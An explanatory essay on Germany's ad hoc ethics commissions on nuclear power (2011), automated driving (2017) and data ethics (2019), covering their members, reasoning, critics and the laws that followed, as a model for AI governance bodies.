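# Germany's ad hoc ethics commissions as a template for AI governance bodies

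## What is an ad hoc ethics commission, and how did the one on nuclear power work?

An ad hoc ethics commission is an advisory panel that a government appoints to answer a specific question and that dissolves once it has reported. Since 2011, German federal governments have appointed such panels on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, on automated driving (2016 to 2017), and on data and algorithmic systems (2018 to 2019). Each time, a technology had caused a dispute about values as much as facts, and the government wanted an answer from people outside its ministries.

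The chancellor or a ministry picks the commission's members and sets their mandate, which covers the question, the deadline and the limits of the task. Scientists serve alongside bishops, trade unionists, managers and retired politicians, and professional ethicists tend to be a minority. The deadline may be eight weeks away, as with nuclear power, or more than a year. The final report is not binding. Parliament can turn it into law, quote it or ignore it, and by then the commission no longer exists, so nobody remains in office to defend or correct the text. Governments may appoint such a commission to learn something, to gain time or to share the blame, and political scientists have tried to distinguish these motives.

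Germany has two other bodies that resemble an ad hoc ethics commission. The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is a standing body established under the Ethics Council Act of 2007. It can choose its own topics, including AI, and return to them later. A parliamentary study commission (Enquete-Kommission) is set up by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, for at most one legislative term and includes both members of parliament and outside experts. Although the Ethics Council had been working for three years when the reactors in Fukushima failed, Chancellor Angela Merkel appointed a new panel.

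### Eight weeks in spring 2011

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power in 2000, when a government of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens agreed with the operators on limited reactor lifetimes that would have closed the last reactors in the early 2020s. In autumn 2010, Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU and its Bavarian sister party CSU) and Free Democrats (FDP) extended the lifetimes of the 17 remaining reactors, by eight years for older ones and 14 for newer ones, so the last would have run into the mid-2030s. The political scientist Miranda Schreurs (2014), who sat on the commission, recalls in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy* that hundreds of thousands of people marched against the extension.

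Less than half a year after that decision, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Merkel took the seven oldest German reactors off the grid for three months; Krümmel, which had a record of technical faults, stayed off too. She then asked the Reactor Safety Commission, a technical body, to inspect the plants, and the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply (the Energy Commission) to consider the ethical basis of energy policy as a whole. The Reactor Safety Commission reported in mid-May that the plants could withstand many severe external hazards, though the ones already offline had weaknesses, for instance against aircraft crashes. The Energy Commission worked from 4 April to 28 May.

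*Deutschlands Energiewende* (2011), the German original of the Ethik-Kommission Sichere Energieversorgung's report, lists 17 members, including the two chairs. Eight were professors: the engineer Matthias Kleiner, who co-chaired the panel and was president of the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder; Ulrich Beck and Ortwin Renn, sociologists known for their work on risk; the biologist Jörg Hacker; the geoscientist Reinhard Hüttl; the consumer researcher Lucia Reisch; Schreurs; and Weyma Lübbe, the only academic philosopher. Five had been politicians: Klaus Töpfer, the other chair, who was a CDU environment minister in the years after Chernobyl; Alois Glück of the CSU; Walter Hirche of the FDP; and Klaus von Dohnanyi and Volker Hauff of the SPD. Cardinal Reinhard Marx and Bishop Ulrich Fischer spoke for the two large churches. Jürgen Hambrecht ran the chemical company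 BASF, one of the country's largest users of electricity, and Michael Vassiliadis led the trade union for mining, chemicals and energy.

Neither environmental organisations nor the nuclear industry had a seat on the commission. Schreurs thinks the chancellor excluded them deliberately, perhaps to limit ideological argument. Ralf Füchs, who headed a foundation close to the Greens, apparently turned down a place because environmental groups were not included.

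The panel heard both camps on 28 April, when about 30 experts spoke in a day-long session broadcast live on television and the internet. In *Ethical question* (2011), a report by Germany's international broadcaster DW, Johannes Teyssen, the head of the energy company E.ON, warns against haste. He calls nuclear power a bridge to renewables and says nobody can shorten a bridge at will when the valley stays as wide as it was. Henrik Paulitz of the anti-nuclear organisation IPPNW told the panel that existing non-nuclear power stations could already meet demand. *Gesellschaftliche Aspekte einer sicheren Energieversorgung* (2011), by the energy researcher Felix Matthes, puts the worst-case damage at several times Germany's entire tax revenue and more than 1,000 times the sum that operators had to keep ready for it. The panel held several of its other meetings behind closed doors.

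### Two positions and one conclusion

The Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply's *Germany's energy transition* (2011) states that the risks of nuclear power were the same after the Fukushima accident in March as before, and that only the perception of them had changed. The accident had struck a high-tech country, nobody could see an end to it for weeks, and it began with an event that the engineers had not designed the plant to withstand. The argument depends mostly on this last point, because a calculated accident probability holds only within its assumptions, such as the maximum height of a tsunami, and events can break those assumptions.

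From there the members split into two groups. One rejected nuclear power categorically, holding that some possible catastrophes may not be weighed against benefits at all. It argued that in road traffic or building safety, people learn from actual accidents and improve their precautions step by step. A worst-case reactor accident would be too catastrophic to learn from in this way, so it is left out of the calculation as "residual risk", and the safety concept can no longer be tested against experience. The damage would also have no clear limit in space, time or social effect, and nobody has the right to ask other people to bear it. The group accepted weighing risks against benefits only where the risks can be assessed.

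The other group made a relativising assessment. It argued that every way of generating electricity carries risk, so the right thing to do is to compare coal, biomass, hydro, wind, solar and nuclear power over their whole life cycles, considering the probability of harm as well as its consequences. Because the comparison depends on place and time, it could count against nuclear power in Germany in 2011 but favour it elsewhere or later.

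The two sides differed most sharply over the usual technical measure of risk, which multiplies the probability of an accident by the damage it would do to give the expected damage. In an invented example, a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people, while a second power source reliably kills ten people a year through air pollution. Both come to ten expected deaths a year, so anyone who treats the formula as binding has to be indifferent between them. The members held that reason does not require this indifference, and that a person may rate one great disaster as worse than many small harms that add up to the same number. The relativising side could agree to this because an unlikely accident may still count for less than a likely one, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability.

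A small risk per reactor also adds up across many reactors. Schreurs cites an estimate of one accident on the scale of Chernobyl per reactor every 10,000 years. For the roughly 430 reactors in the world, Schreurs calculates that this means one about every 25 years, which is the interval between Chernobyl and Fukushima.

The members acknowledged that they had not settled their dispute, but they agreed that Germany should stop using its reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace their capacity in an ecologically, economically and socially acceptable way. They wrote that people could accept this without opposing nuclear power on principle. The relativising members reached this position by comparing the risks of different energy sources. The others, who held that the nuclear risk was impermissible and should not be weighed at all, arguably conceded more by agreeing to tolerate it for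 up to ten more years.

[Correction: the last sentence above slips into the first person and should read: "The second group paid the higher price, since it agreed to tolerate for up to ten more years a risk that, on its own view, nobody may weigh at all."]

The agreement depends on the factual claim that less risky replacements exist. Without that claim, the panel would split again. Members who compare risks would have to support keeping the reactors, or at least delaying their closure, while those who reject the risk outright would still want them closed, whatever replaced them.

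For renewables and energy saving, the members said that almost all scientific studies supported the claim, but named none at that point. For fossil fuels, they said it held to a lesser extent, and only if Germany kept to its climate targets. Yet Hüttl and Ossing (2011), in *Der Ausstieg aus der Atomenergie und die Energiebilanz Deutschlands*, explain that the panel gave natural gas the main role in the transition and wanted the gas and coal plants already under construction to go online. The lawyer Reinhart Wettmann (2011), in *Germany’s withdrawal from nuclear energy*, a paper for a foundation close to the SPD, expected ten gigawatts of fossil capacity to fill the gap by 2013 and saw a need for ten more by 2022. He added that the big generators preferred cheap coal to cleaner gas.

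As environment minister in the 1990s, Merkel liked to point out publicly that coal had cost far more lives than nuclear plants, the journalist Patrick Bahners recalls in *Die Physikerin* (2011). Under the relativising method, a year of coal could therefore well be judged worse than the year of nuclear power it replaced. The commission's members saw this difficulty and listed six things that could not simply replace the lost nuclear power, among them imported nuclear power, fossil fuels and rationing. But their ethical chapter contains no calculation, and they left the problem to later monitoring.

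### From report to law

The coalition announced its phase-out by the end of May. On 30 June the Bundestag passed the amendment to the Atomic Energy Act by 513 votes to 79, with eight abstentions, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011). *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*, a chronicle entry by the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), records that the yes votes came from the CDU/CSU, FDP, SPD and Greens, and most of the no votes from the Left Party.

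| What the Energy Commission recommended | What followed |
|---|---|
| Exit within a decade, sooner if possible | Exit by the end of 2022 |
| The eight reactors already offline stay off | Permanent closure in 2011 |
| The others run only until less risky capacity can replace them | Fixed closing dates between 2015 and 2022 |
| Yearly monitoring, as a basis for deciding which reactor closes when | Yearly reports to the government on grids, power stations, renewables and efficiency |
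| An independent parliamentary representative for the energy transition | Absent from Wettmann's account of the package |
| A National Forum for public debate | Absent from Wettmann's account of the package |

The third row matters most. The panel had tied each closure to a condition and wanted someone to check the condition every year. The Bundestag set fixed dates for the closures instead. This gave investors the certainty the panel had also asked for, but it removed the only check that could have shown whether the factual premise had failed.

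Germany kept to the phase-out schedule almost to the end. After Russia's attack on Ukraine cut gas supplies, the government let the last three reactors, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim II, run past the December 2022 deadline. They went off the grid in April 2023, a date also given in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2026).

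### Was the result fixed beforehand?

Critics from opposite sides have said that the panel had reached its conclusion before it met. In *Das Restrisiko aktualisieren*, published in a left-wing weekly in April 2011, Markus Ströhlein wrote that Merkel had excluded declared opponents of nuclear power, appointed hardly any ethicists and asked for an exit "with a sense of proportion". He considered the word "ethics" ideological decoration. Bahners criticized the timetable. Merkel had told the Bundestag on 17 March that the situation after the three-month moratorium would differ from the one before it, and that she had deliberately kept the period short. He concluded that this was not a moratorium, because it created a fait accompli.

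Hüttl, a member of the commission, wrote with his co-author in the same year that the chancellor had convened it to develop non-nuclear alternatives, and that the parties had already settled on an exit before Fukushima and differed only over its timing. DW's *No delay* (2011) describes the task similarly, as forging a national consensus on how to replace nuclear power. Merkel also had party-political reasons. Two weeks after the accident, the CDU lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for more than half a century, to a coalition under a Green premier. Wettmann adds that the FDP was collapsing, so she might need the Greens or the SPD as coalition partners in 2013.

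In an open letter of May 2021, quoted in the regional magazine Lausitzmagazin (2022), the physicist André Thess wrote that all eight professors on the commission had apparently let politicians co-opt them and had delivered the expected result. In a newspaper comment, *Energiewende*, Thess (2021) criticized the commission mainly because its task was not open-ended and there was no proper risk analysis. He asked, for example, whether anyone had weighed faster climate change without nuclear power against slower change with it. Thess, who holds a chair in energy storage, has taken a side in the debate himself. In *Stuttgarter Erklärung*, Thess, Schwarz and colleagues (2022) called on the Bundestag to repeal the nuclear exit and keep the reactors running.

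According to Thess, Kleiner rejected the criticism in a very short email, while another professor from the panel, whom Thess does not name, answered thoughtfully and self-critically. Schreurs gives a fuller defence, though she wrote it years before the letter. She describes long and intense meetings, dozens of expert interviews and a warning from the head of BASF that a faster switch would be very expensive for industry. In the report, the members also insist that none of them had given up their basic position.

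Hüttl's account makes it hard to deny that the commission's direction was set before its first meeting. It is less clear whether Merkel chose the members to fit that direction. She left out the organised camps on both sides, but that also left nobody with a professional reason to argue for running the reactors longer. There is little evidence for the claim that the professors bent their judgement. Beck had criticised the nuclear industry's risk calculations since the 1980s, so he hardly needed Merkel's influence to reach that position, though his record also makes it look more likely that she chose him for his views. Thess's strongest complaint is about the missing risk analysis, because it challenges the premise on which the two camps had agreed.

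It is harder to establish what the panel itself changed. *Last decade of German nuclear power*, by the industry news service World Nuclear News, reports that Merkel announced the phase-out on the basis of the ethics report. But her stated reason doesn't prove that the report caused the decision, and the final phase-out date was close to the one that had applied before autumn 2010. The report may have mattered more because it helped a coalition that had just extended the reactors' lifetimes to reverse course, and because four party groups could accept the text. It also helped close the subject. The member of parliament Steffen Kanitz (2015) argued that a commission on nuclear waste need not assess nuclear power at length, since the Energy Commission, among others, had already done so.

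### The exit under review in 2025 and 2026

The debate over the nuclear exit has since reopened. In *Der Atomausstieg als strategischer Fehler*, Peters and Klute (2026) call the exit a strategic mistake and set out a plan for reversing it. Their article appeared in atw, a journal close to the nuclear industry. Björn Peters advises companies on energy and specialises in the economics of nuclear power, and Rainer Klute founded a pro-nuclear association. They do not discuss the Energy Commission, but they quote three senior politicians on nuclear power. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in March 2026 that Europe had made a strategic mistake in turning away from nuclear power. Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed with her and regretted the German exit, but called it irreversible. Economics minister Katherina Reiche wants to use nuclear technology again through small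 modular reactors, but rules out a return to the old plants.

In spring 2026 the far-right AfD asked the Bundestag to stop the dismantling of closed nuclear reactors and to have the government appoint an expert commission on restarting them. It relied on KernD, an association of nuclear suppliers and former operators, which estimated that a restart would cost one to three billion euros per plant and take about three years. All the other groups on the environment committee voted against the motion on 20 May. According to the Bundestag, the SPD pointed to KernD's economic interest and to a ministry report of November 2025 on how far the dismantling had gone at each site, while the Greens objected that the estimates came from lobby groups and that the operators did not want to reverse course. The AfD's draft mandate assumed that the Atomic Energy Act would be changed. Under it, the commission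 was to rank the reactors and provide costs and a timetable, but not to consider whether Germany should run them at all.

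## What did the commission on automated driving decide, and what became law?

In 2016 the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the next ethics commission, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (the Driving Commission), to develop "the necessary ethical guidelines" for cars that nobody could buy yet. The Energy Commission of 2011, by contrast, had judged reactors that had been running for decades. The Driving Commission first met on 30 September 2016. Its chair, the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, presented the report with Dobrindt on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017).

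The commission concentrated on Levels 4 and 5, the top two levels of the 0-to-5 scale that engineers use for automation. At Level 3, a car drives itself in certain situations, but a person must take over within seconds when the system signals. At Level 4, the system drives alone under defined conditions, such as in one part of a town, and can bring the car to a safe stop without help. At Level 5, it drives alone on any road.

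### Fourteen members, two of them from carmakers

The transport ministry's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI 2017), lists 14 members. Di Fabio, Dirk Heckmann and Eric Hilgendorf were law professors, and Kay Nehm was a former federal public prosecutor. Manfred Broy headed a Bavarian centre for digitalisation, Henning Kagermann the academy of engineering sciences, and Armin Grunwald the Bundestag's office for technology assessment. Matthias Lutz-Bachmann directed a humanities institute in Frankfurt, Christoph Lütge held a chair in business ethics in Munich, and Anton Losinger was an auxiliary bishop. August Markl led the automobile club ADAC and Klaus Müller the federation of consumer organisations. Two members came from the car industry. Renata Jungo Brüngger sat on Daimler's management board, and Ulrich Eichhorn ran research and development at Volkswagen.

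Five working groups prepared material on unavoidable harm, data, human-machine interaction, the ethical context beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. The full commission met five times at the ministry. It also questioned nine outside experts in January 2017, including the chairman of the German Ethics Council and a managing director of the carmakers' association, and spent a day test-driving experimental cars.

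The carmakers' seats are an obvious target for criticism, because companies that hoped to sell automated cars helped to write the conditions for selling them. Nuclear operators had no such seat in 2011. The rules themselves are harder to criticise. They move accountability from the motorist to manufacturers and operators, require these companies to keep improving cars they have already sold, and leave drivers in control of their data. The members did give carmakers one reassurance, writing that automated systems bring no special liability risks for a manufacturer that does everything one can reasonably expect. The lack of seats for pedestrians and cyclists may be a bigger problem. The ADAC represented motorists, but no organisation represented these two groups, who bear a risk from automated cars without the benefit of riding in them.

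### The twenty rules

Under Rule 2, the state may license an automated system only if it is expected to cause less harm than human drivers do, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If the balance is positive, accidents that no technology can prevent are no reason to keep the system off the road. This is similar to the relativising assessment of 2011, because it compares the car's risks with those of what it replaces and doesn't require the car to be completely safe.

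The word "promises" matters because nobody can count a car's accidents in regular traffic before it drives there, so the licensing authority has to rely on a forecast. The members asked how much safer the system must be for society to accept it, and which methods would give reliable confidence, but answered neither question.

The commission said that introducing automated cars may be a moral duty if they can prevent accidents, but that a law forcing everyone to use them would be ethically questionable. "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom," its members wrote.

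The commission applied ordinary product liability principles to self-driving cars. It wanted vehicle keepers and users to decide whether the data their cars record may be passed on or used, with serious alternatives for people who refuse. Its members had seen search engines and social networks establish their own practices before lawmakers acted. They also objected to central control of all traffic unless total surveillance could be safely ruled out.

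Several rules deal with the handover between human and machine. It must always be clear who is driving, and the car should record this. Engineers should design the system so that it almost never has to return control abruptly, and in an emergency the car must reach a safe condition by itself.

The report distinguishes software that engineers train during development from software that keeps learning on the road. Continued learning makes cars behave differently from one another, so an authority can no longer assume that they all behave like the one it tested. The commission therefore wanted to keep such software out of safety-critical functions until there was enough certainty that it judges situations correctly. It could still be used for other tasks, such as adapting to a driver's personal style. The commission also proposed that a neutral body collect dangerous situations in a central catalogue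 and use it to develop common standards and acceptance tests.

Engineers were divided on how useful the report was. Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* collects expert reactions. In it, Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering in Darmstadt, finds hardly any concrete guidance for programmers and thinks other experts should have handled rules 15 to 20. Karsten Lemmer of the German Aerospace Center says in effect that research was at too early a stage for final answers, and praises the report as a framework for legal and public debate. Winner's complaint is fair for rule 2, which gives no number or method, but weaker for the ban on sorting victims by age or sex, because a tester can check whether the software uses such features.

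### When the car cannot avoid harm

Rule 5 requires engineers to design vehicles so that critical situations, including dilemmas, do not arise. Engineers can restrict a car to roads it can handle, give it better sensors and brakes, add warning signals for people at risk, and program it to drive defensively.

If harm is unavoidable, rule 7 gives human life top priority, so the car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The members knew that this ranking can fail. Hitting a road tanker damages property, but the oil spill may injure people, as may an accident that cuts off a city's electricity. They adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases, whereas no system could yet calculate all the consequences.

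Rule 8 covers the choice between one life and another. The report gives the example of a driver on a hillside road who suddenly sees children ahead and must either steer over the cliff or risk killing them. A human driver decides for himself whether to accept his own death, but in an automated car a programmer would have decided for him long before, without knowing the situation. The commission concluded that nobody can program such decisions in a way that is beyond ethical doubt.

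The commission also made a legal argument. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, and a court considers the special circumstances afterwards. Such a judgement is hard to turn into an instruction written in advance. But German law does settle some questions of life and death beforehand, for example through the criteria that determine which patient gets a donor organ first. General rules are therefore possible in principle, and the commission went on to write one.

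### How rule 9 forbids offsetting but allows fewer injuries

Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and offsetting victims against one another. But "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The text doesn't define "not involved", which surely includes a pedestrian on the pavement, though it's less clear whether it includes a cyclist in the same lane.

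The ban and the permission seem to contradict each other, because a program that minimises the number of victims may steer a car into one person instead of three. The members' solution depends on timing.

The commission's members started from a February 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a power in the Aviation Security Act to shoot down hijacked passenger planes. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. The members conceded that lawyers and philosophers dispute this position but thought lawmakers should observe it.

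The passengers in such a plane are identifiable, whereas a programmer writes the software before anyone knows who will be in an accident. The members argued that if the program reduces every road user's risk equally, it was in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later harms. They compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the general risk of infection but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

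They concluded the opposite about the emergency itself, where they held that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several and that it is always a wrong if an automated vehicle kills someone. The manufacturer may still escape liability, as an airbag maker may if it took every reasonable precaution but an airbag inflates improperly and kills a passenger. A program can therefore be permissible even though what it does in a particular case is a wrong.

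This works well for earlier braking or lower speeds, which protect everyone on every trip. It is harder to accept for code that selects the smaller group of victims, because that code runs only in emergencies, and the commission's members rejected making that choice in an emergency.

The Driving Commission did not resolve the case in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question left is how many of them can survive. It seemed reasonable to demand the course of action that leads to the fewest deaths, but the members wrote that they had not brought this discussion to a satisfactory end or reached consensus in every respect, and they suggested further studies. The Driving Commission thus published its disagreement, whereas the Energy Commission had found a conclusion that both of its camps could sign.

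### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the words "in equal measure". A country has 900,000 car occupants and 100,000 cyclists. Each has a 10 in a million risk of dying in traffic in a given year, so ten people die. Carmakers can choose between two programs.

| | Risk per occupant, in a million | Risk per cyclist, in a million | Occupants killed | Cyclists killed | All deaths |
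|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Programme A | 6 | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Programme B | 4 | 14 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 5 |

On total harm alone, both programmes pass rule 2, and B saves one more life than A. But the reasoning behind rule 9 supports only A, which makes every person safer than today. B makes occupants safer by putting cyclists at greater risk, and a cyclist has no reason to agree to this, even before anyone knows who will be in an accident.

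A defender of B could answer that people should choose without knowing whether they will travel by car or by bicycle. They would then prefer B, because its average risk is 5 in a million instead of 6. But cyclists know that they cycle. The members' argument relies on nobody knowing who the individual victims will be, and it fails once people know that they belong to the group that loses. The vaccination comparison has the same limit, because doctors don't vaccinate a patient they know the vaccine would harm.

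The wording may be stricter than the reason behind it. Under a hypothetical Programme C, the risk would be 4 in a million for occupants and 9 in a million for cyclists, resulting in 4.5 deaths. Everyone would be safer than today, and fewer people would die than under A or B, but the reduction in risk wouldn't be equal, so the report's justification, read literally, doesn't cover C. The appeal to everyone's interest does favour C over the present state, though cyclists could still object that their risk would be 6 in a million under A.

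Many people would program cars differently. In the Moral Machine, an online survey with results published in 2018, millions of volunteers around the world tended to spare larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, although rule 9 forbids choosing by age. The respondents were not a representative sample, and the commission had reported a year earlier, but a better sample would hardly have changed its view. If the ban on ranking people by age follows from human dignity, it has to hold even when most people disagree.

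### From the rules to the Road Traffic Act

Germany's first law on automated driving, which covered Level 3 cars, took effect on 21 June 2017, one day after the commission presented its report. The government had introduced the draft law in February, so the commission's finished rules came too late to shape it.

The cabinet responded to the report on 23 August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In the action plan, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2017) called the rules the first such guidelines in the world and promised to make the principles for unavoidable accidents legally binding. It named three: avoid such situations as far as possible, put people before property, and never rank people by personal features. The plan's summary of the report includes the ban on offsetting, but these three principles do not. The government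 also promised a catalogue of scenarios for a neutral body still to be chosen, and further study of dilemmas, accompanied by a public institution. Members of parliament later complained, in a question to the government published by the Deutscher Bundestag, that nobody knew how it had carried out the plan.

The clearest result came four years later with the Autonomous Driving Act, which Kirchmair (2021), in *Mit Auto-Autos gegen die Klimakrise?*, dates to 27 July 2021. It allows Level 4 vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system may not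 weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

In its reasons for the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the Bundesregierung says that the clause takes account of the commission's findings, citing rule 7 by number. This is firmer evidence of influence on the text than exists for the Energy Commission. But the government also derives the clause from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and life, so a similar ban might have come without any commission. It defends the general wording on the grounds that rules for individual dilemmas would always have gaps, and this argument is also the best reply to Winner.

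Other parts of the report had less influence on the law. The government's draft of Section 1e contains neither rule 2's comparison with human drivers nor an express ban on offsetting. Manufacturers therefore have to consult the constitution and the 2006 judgment to learn whether software may choose the smaller number of victims. The keeper of a car is still liable for damage regardless of fault. This protects victims, who can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer, but often cannot prove a software fault.

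Rule 8 had also suggested an independent federal agency to investigate accidents involving automated vehicles and draw lessons from them. Even Winner supported this. The 2017 plan reduced the idea to an institution that would follow the debate on dilemmas, and the 2021 bill did not create the agency. The bill's cost estimate covers new work at the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), the federal office for information security and the state authorities, but no new body. Vehicle keepers must store data on accidents and near-accidents, and the KBA may collect them. Because the KBA also grants the operating permits, it may be reviewing its own decision when it examines an accident.

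The commission has a good answer to the objection that its dilemma rules focus too much on cases that hardly ever happen. Only one of its five working groups dealt with unavoidable harm, rule 5 puts prevention first, and the members admitted that no car could yet predict the outcome of an accident as reliably as the textbook cases assume. Section 1e is also mostly about ordinary safety, such as radio links and stopping safely. However, the statute adopted the answers to rare dilemmas almost word for word and left out the agency that would have learned from real accidents.

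### The law in 2025 and 2026

A 2022 ordinance added detailed procedures for approving Level 4 vehicles, and a 2025 ordinance allowed remote driving. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), the KBA stated on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. The dilemma clause of section 1e had therefore not yet applied to any vehicle in regular service, almost five years after parliament passed it. Driverless buses and similar vehicles were running in many cities, but only as trials. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen planned to launch robotaxis for business customers during 2026.

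The KBA had approved one Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, for up to 95 km/h, and one from BMW, for up to 60 km/h. Buyers paid about 6,000 euros extra. Both companies announced in early 2026 that they would drop the option because it cost too much and too few customers wanted it.

The research service reports that studies and companies see the lack of common international rules and standards as the main obstacle, because makers can't profit from a car they can sell only in Germany. EU type approval for Level 4 covers only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom also calls for changes in Germany, including more centralised approvals and a simpler procedure for adding neighbouring streets to an approved area.

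Bitkom also wants to let a company act as the "technical supervisor", who can switch off a driverless vehicle from outside and approve its manoeuvres. In 2021 the government reserved this role for a natural person so that a firm's internal organisation could not interfere with the supervisor's duties.

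## What did the Data Ethics Commission propose, and did Europe follow it?

The federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission on 18 July 2018. It had to consider almost any software that uses data about people or helps to make decisions about them, whereas the Driving Commission had dealt with one kind of machine. The CDU, CSU and SPD had promised the new commission in their coalition agreement that year, hoping that clear answers would speed up digitalisation and settle conflicts over data. The government asked for ethical guidelines and specific recommendations within a year, and grouped its questions under algorithm-based decisions, AI and data. The commission presented its opinion on 23 October 2019.

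### Sixteen members and no dissent

Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna, and Christiane Woopen, a professor of medical ethics in Cologne, chaired the Data Ethics Commission. The summary of its opinion lists 14 other members. They included Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner; Marit Hansen, his counterpart in the state of Schleswig-Holstein; Dieter Kempf, president of the Federation of German Industries; Wolfgang Wahlster, who led the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence; and Paul Nemitz, who advised the European Commission's justice department. Klaus Müller, head of the consumer federation vzbv, and Dirk Heckmann had already sat on the Driving Commission.

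Hansen writes in *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020), an issue of the computing magazine FIfF-Kommunikation, that few of the commission's members had solid training in ethics and that lawyers were the largest professional group. She thinks this suited the task. The members met for at least two days a month, unpaid. They quickly agreed on abstract principles but argued over the details, so they worked through concrete cases.

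The Data Ethics Commission adopted all 75 recommendations by consensus. Hansen (2021), in *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, explains that members reworked the text until everyone found it acceptable enough, and that nobody filed a dissenting vote. Any remaining disagreement is therefore harder to see than in the Driving Commission, which had admitted in print where it could not agree. Such disagreement may explain why so many of the recommendations only ask the government to "consider" something.

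### AI as one kind of algorithmic system

The members merged the government's first two groups of questions. In their view, AI is one kind of algorithmic system among many and raises much the same ethical and legal questions as the others. For example, a customer denied a loan goes without it whether the bank used a neural network or a points table written by an employee. Wendehorst adds in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* that arguing about the proper definition of AI is not useful.

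People can check a points table line by line but not a neural network. The commission addressed this problem by proposing duties to explain decisions. It also wrote that public authorities may have to do without overly complex systems because they must justify each decision.

They then divided the subject into two perspectives. The data perspective covers where data come from and what rights people have in them. The members rejected ownership of data but thought that someone who contributed to the data may be able to demand that a company stop using them, correct them or grant access to them, and in rare cases share the profits. How far these rights go depends on the person's contribution, the interests on each side and the balance of power.

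The algorithm perspective covers a system's effects on people, including people whose data it never used. Suppose an employer trains software on the files of former staff to rank new applicants. Whether the employer may use those files is a data question that concerns the former staff. The algorithm question is whether the ranking is fair to the applicants, and fully anonymizing the files does not settle it.

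### Three ways to share a decision with a machine

The commission distinguished three types of decision by how much they leave to a human. Hiring can illustrate all of them:

- In an algorithm-based decision, a human decides, using information that software has calculated. A recruiter reads every application and also looks at a computed test score.
- In an algorithm-driven decision, a human still decides, but the software's output narrows the real choice. The software ranks 500 applicants and the recruiter has time to read the top 20.
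- In an algorithm-determined decision, the consequence follows automatically. The software sends a rejection to everyone below a certain score.

The second type matters most for the law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employer could avoid the restriction by having a recruiter confirm the ranking. The commission's members wanted extra protection for the first two types as well, because such systems can influence people's lives almost as much as fully automatic ones. The European Court of Justice extended protection to some of these cases in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

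### Five levels of criticality

The commission's best-known proposal is a scale of criticality, its measure of how much harm a system could do. An assessor considers how severe and how likely the potential harm is. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the effect on society as a whole, which may be greater than the sum of the individual harms. Likelihood depends on factors including the software's role in the decision and whether anyone can reverse the effects. The assessment can also depend on whether the state or a company runs the system, and on how much market power the company has.

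| Level | Potential for harm | What the commission proposed | Hansen's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special rules, only the general quality requirements for products | Drinks machine, spam filter that the user checks |
| 2 | Some | Labelling and a published risk assessment; where needed, checks after launch, disclosure to supervisors and access rights for those affected | Prices that change with demand |
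| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, possibly approval before launch | Prices that differ from person to person |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, possibly publication of the factors, their weights and the data used, and a live interface for constant supervision | Personal prices set by a company with market power |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban | Autonomous weapons |

The pricing examples show that the level does not depend on the technique alone. Much the same software gets a higher level when it targets individuals, and a higher one still when customers have no alternative.

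Suppose a company with 300 employees uses the ranking software, and a recruiter reads every application in the order it suggests. A bad ranking could keep someone from getting a job, perhaps because of their sex or origin, so Level 1 is too low under the criteria. Level 2 seems about right, because the software affects few people, the recruiter can correct it, and a rejected applicant can try elsewhere.

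If the recruiter reads only the top 20 of 500 applications, the ranking in effect rejects the other 480, and nobody will notice a mistake among them, which points to Level 3. If one provider ranks applicants for most large employers in an industry, the same mistake is repeated each time a person applies to one of them, which supports Level 4. Use by a public employer would also raise the system's level, because the members wanted to treat state use as particularly sensitive. Software that only checks whether a certificate is missing could drop to Level 1, as long as someone asks the applicant for it.

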